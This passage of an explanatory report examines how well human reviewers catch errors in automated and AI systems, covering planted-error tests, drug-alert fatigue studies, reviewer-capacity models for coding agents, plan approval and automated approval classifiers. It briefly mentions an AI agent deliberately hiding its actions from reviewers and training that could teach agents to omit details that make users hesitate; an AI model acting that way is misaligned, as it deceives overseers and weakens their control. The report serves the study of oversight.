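Tests can also interfere with real decisions when reviewers learn that a case was not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that the system did not add a threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A loan officer might likewise drop an objection on learning that the file was real. The bank should therefore investigate the objection before saying whether the file was a test, or make clear that "not a test" means the problem may be genuine.

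Reviewers may resent a manager who tries to trick them, especially if their jobs depend on the result. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 17, a bank would fail 13 in 100 officers who really catch 90% of errors, and those officers could fairly complain. The bank could reduce resentment by announcing the programme in advance, explaining each miss and using early results only for training. Chen and Howe told participants about the inserted images, and the participants still found more targets, so planted errors can affect behaviour even when reviewers know about them.

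The most serious limit is that a company can plant only errors it has thought of. Students who saw planted Ts got no better at finding Os. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which seeing water bottles often did not help people find rare guns, although seeing one kind of tool often did help them find rare tools of another kind. Planted errors may help reviewers find other errors in the same broad category, but planted arithmetic mistakes probably won't prepare a reviewer for an AI agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

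A high detection rate is therefore evidence only about the kinds of error in the test. The company should report, for example, that "reviewers caught 85% of planted identity mix-ups", not that "reviewers catch 85% of errors". It can test more kinds of error by asking outsiders to invent new ones and by adding every real failure that reviewers missed. The detection rate will probably fall when new kinds are added, so managers who are judged on it have a reason to keep planting the old ones.

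## Changes to alerts, workload and procedure that improve detection

Once a company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, it can test whether a change helps them catch more. Reviewers usually welcome fewer alerts, so a fall in complaints does not show that they are catching more errors. The best evidence comes from studies that counted how many errors got through with and without a change, and most of those studies concern prescriptions.

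### Removing low-value alerts

In a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, software alerted doctors only to drug combinations that are especially risky for critically ill patients. The units introduced this short list one after another, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review article in German, reports that patients received high-risk combinations 12% to 14% less often. They also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored them properly when they received a risky combination.

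Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the result partly reflects introducing a short list rather than shortening a long one. Pharmacies have also had good results with short lists. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a study in which software warned pharmacists about only eight critical pairs of drugs. Dispensing of these pairs fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions, a drop of 31% (95% confidence interval 13% to 50%).

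Removing some alerts does not necessarily make people pay more attention to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) studied a Baltimore hospital that switched off its alerts for intermediate-severity drug interactions in January 2014 and kept those for severe ones. The table compares orders that produced a single alert in the five months before and after the change.

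| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but removing alerts that doctors rarely accepted could have raised it without any change in attention. Suppose doctors had also accepted 175 severe alerts before the change. The other 223 acceptances would then have come from about 14,800 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%.

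Doctors accepted duplicate alerts at the same rate as before and allergy alerts slightly less often. If fewer interruptions had freed up attention, they should have accepted both more often. The change spared doctors thousands of interruptions, but some of the lost acceptances might have prevented harm, which Knight and colleagues did not measure. They also couldn't tell whether doctors who accepted an alert later entered the same order again, as doctors in Seoul often did.

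The Baltimore software also made overriding an alert easier than accepting it. Overriding let the order through with one click, while accepting erased the order, so a doctor who still wanted to treat the patient had to write another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. An approval prompt should therefore make refusing an action, or asking for a safer version, as easy as approving it.

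### Ranking alerts by severity

Another approach is to keep the alerts but make the serious ones look different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and, for the most severe, used hard stops, which prevent the doctor from placing the order. The other did not distinguish between levels of severity.

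Doctors at the first centre accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second. A hard stop would produce 100% acceptance even if nobody read the alert, so this figure does not show that the doctors paid attention. The dangerous orders did not go through, but a hard stop also blocks a doctor who has a good reason to proceed.

The result for moderately severe alerts is better evidence about attention. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the first centre and 10% at the second. But the centres may have differed in other ways, and Paterno and colleagues did not compare either centre before and after a change.

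Ranking alerts also requires agreement about which ones are severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. The companies that supply the interaction lists usually know nothing about the individual patient, so they rate each interaction for a generic patient.

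Even the most severe category of alerts can contain many false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88% of them. Almost half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of anticoagulant. Other false alarms arose because the software ignored measurements such as the patient's heart rhythm, or used too long a time window to decide whether two drugs overlapped.

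A company that uses AI agents could look for the same pattern in its log of approval prompts. If one harmless command accounts for half of the prompts, a rule that allows it would save more attention than changing the prompts' colours. The rule has to be narrow, unlike the ones that let Claude Code run any Python program.

### How many cases to send to a person

Sending every doubtful case to a reviewer may seem safest, but each case uses attention that a later one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this trade-off for coding agents. In the model, a guard made up of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on the number of reviews, ℓ:

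r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. With C = 25, reliability is 0.6 at the 45th review and reaches 0.2 at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. The table shows the share of these 83 that got through.

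| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer 64% of the actions means 80 reviews. With C = 25, the reviewer's reliability averages about 0.65 over 80 reviews, but only 0.48 over 125. With 80 reviews, the guard lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer catches enough more of the others to make up for it.

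This depends on the guard being able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. If it chose the 80 actions at random, and the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would see 64% of the dangerous actions and catch 65% of those, so about 59% would get through. If the reviewer saw everything, about 52% would get through. (Turan's figure of 57% is higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the queue.) A company with a poor guard could therefore let more dangerous actions through by sending the reviewer fewer cases.

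Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation cannot show that real reviewers tire in this way or that 64% is the right share for any company. It also depends on Turan's judgement of which actions were dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately (agreement score 0.52).

Real reviewers don't start out perfect, either. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The English breast screening experts' detection did not measurably fall, so their curve would be almost flat, and sending them more cases would take more time without reducing detection. A company could estimate its own reviewers' curve by planting errors at different points in a shift.

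The right number of alerts may also change during the day. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting it for the person who monitors a submarine's computer network. Software would estimate how busy that person is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. But an intrusion may do the most damage at those times, so the software would also send more alerts whenever the submarine's external connections were active. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts.

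### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may never form a view of their own, so some designs make them commit to a judgement before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this with two other ways of making people think, which were showing the AI's answer after a 30-second wait and showing it only when people pressed a button. Among other things, the 199 online participants had to pick out the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in pictures of meals. The simulated AI recognised it 75% of the time.

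| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Answer shown at once, with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three designs meant to make people think | 27% | 57% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the designs were not detectably better than showing the AI's answer immediately. Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, the averages imply that the designs reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Having people judge first worked no better than having them wait or press a button.

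*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements before and after they saw wrong advice. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI gave the wrong answer on one of three cases. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

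The advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not reliably different from the other group's 34% with the AI's answer in view. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, but another 32 chose "medium", so the wrong advice more often made people unsure than persuaded them. A second experiment, with 260 people, also found no reliable difference once both groups had seen the AI's answer.

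Medical studies have not found a clear benefit either. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit for physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected 29 wrong judgements but overturned 38 right ones, leaving nine more errors.

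Professionals may also hold on to their first answer too firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who made a judgment before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds, and agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it less was not clearly an improvement. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first took no extra time, which removes one common objection to it.

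Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, the problem that judging first is meant to solve. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own work. The bias was stronger among paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people solved brain teasers better if they first tried without AI, but the AI's answers were always helpful, so the experiment did not test whether people catch errors.

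The first judgement may be more useful if nobody can revise it. When it differs from the AI's answer, the software could send the case to another person, who would see both. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a human auditor or committee examines any disagreement. They did not test it. It could be expensive, because in the earlier example of a physician and a 96% accurate AI, more than a quarter of recordings would need a third opinion.

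### Approving a plan instead of each step

Programmers can check an agent's plan before it starts work, although they can't write a whole program themselves before looking at the agent's version. Reviewing the plan replaces a long series of approval prompts with one decision, and Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual actions.

But people can also accept a faulty plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

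None of the questions reliably reduced acceptance of faulty work compared with asking no questions. People asked about assumptions accepted less faulty work than people asked about changes to a step, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people asked about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people asked no questions. Participants rated the two kinds of question together as most helpful, although the combination did not measurably improve their accuracy.

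An agent may also fail to follow a sound plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan to "remove old files", for example, may not specify which files the agent considers old.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. The reviewer can see how they fit together, which is hard to judge from separate prompts. A review at that point comes too late for actions the agent cannot undo, so payments and permanent deletions would still need their own prompts.

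### Second reviewers, breaks and practice

A second reviewer is most useful if they know something the first does not. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the alerts that doctors had overridden. They recommended a change in 3.2% of these, and doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations, or about one for every 40 overrides reviewed. If each review took two minutes, a pharmacist would spend about 80 minutes per accepted recommendation, which is reasonable if the change prevents a serious bleed but not if it corrects a trivial discrepancy.

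These pharmacists knew that a doctor had already dismissed the alert, which may have made them more inclined to dismiss it too. To keep the second check independent, the software should hide the first decision until the second person has made their own. A company that cannot do this for every case could reserve it for irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from an approval. A programmer with a deadline, for example, has a reason to approve the agent's work.

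Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and splitting long periods of oversight among several people, but they give no measurements of how these affect the review of AI agents. A half-hour rest could restore the attention of Mackworth's observers, so breaks probably help people who watch a live display. Breaks would help less with a queue of approval prompts if, as in Anthropic's experiment, most people approve dangerous commands even early in a session.

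A drawback of rotation is that a reviewer who takes over an agent's work halfway through needs time to catch up, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. It may be better to change reviewers between tasks than every hour.

Practice without AI is meant to preserve the knowledge people need to recognise a bad answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves, but do not report that this raises detection. A company could test this by having half its reviewers work without AI one day a week, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches after six months. It would also learn how well its staff perform alone, which it needs to know to judge whether the AI improves their work.

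If reviewers spend a fifth of the week practising and their quota stays the same, they have 20% less time for each case, and detection could fall even as their skill improves. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to remove targets that reward volume, such as those Cigna's doctors faced.

### Supporting reviewers or replacing them

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should consider an overseer's needs as important as an agent's capabilities. They argue mainly that agents work in too many situations for anyone to list every failure in advance, so somebody has to judge the agents' actions in context. If people hand over more of this work because they do it badly, they will lose the skill and awareness they need when an agent fails.

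Mitchell and colleagues also describe, but do not measure, a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often train models on people's ratings or approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may produce agents that write more confident summaries and leave out details that would make a user hesitate. This loop would make careless approvals harmful even when the approved action was safe.

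Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent acts on the user's authority and its abilities may change faster than users can adjust. This is their reply to optimists who expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They partly accept the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, but point out that using an explanation takes attention. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people answered correctly only 8% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation.

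The opposing view is that companies should hand routine approvals to automated checks, as Anthropic did when it made its classifier the default in Claude Code. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and its detection rate did not fall during long sessions. Each safe prompt it handles also gives users one less chance to get into the habit of approving without reading. Supporters can point out that most attempts to make people think harder have produced small or inconsistent gains, so a company that waits for a better design leaves its users poorly protected in the meantime.

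The two sides overlap. Mitchell and colleagues would also use automated checks for anything that does not require judgement, and would let agents do some things without approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. They disagree mostly about routine actions that need some judgement. For example, "clean up the PR" may or may not give an agent permission to overwrite a project's history. An automated check can misread what the user meant, while the user knows but may not read the approval prompt.

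People also need to check any automated check they rely on. Conklin and colleagues propose logging every case their system handles without a person and having people regularly review a sample. This would reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose a check allows 100,000 actions a week and ten of them are dangerous. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including a dangerous one, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may still miss it.

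Planted errors give a better estimate. If a company submits 500 known dangerous actions and the check blocks 89%, the true rate for actions of that kind is probably within three percentage points of 89%. People could then concentrate on the cases where the check was least certain and on any reports of damage. A second automated check would help if it failed on different cases, but two checks built on the same model may miss the same ones.

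Whoever examines these cases must still be able to recognise a dangerous action. An engineer who has let the automated check handle nearly everything for a year will have had little practice, so the argument for regular work without AI applies to them too.
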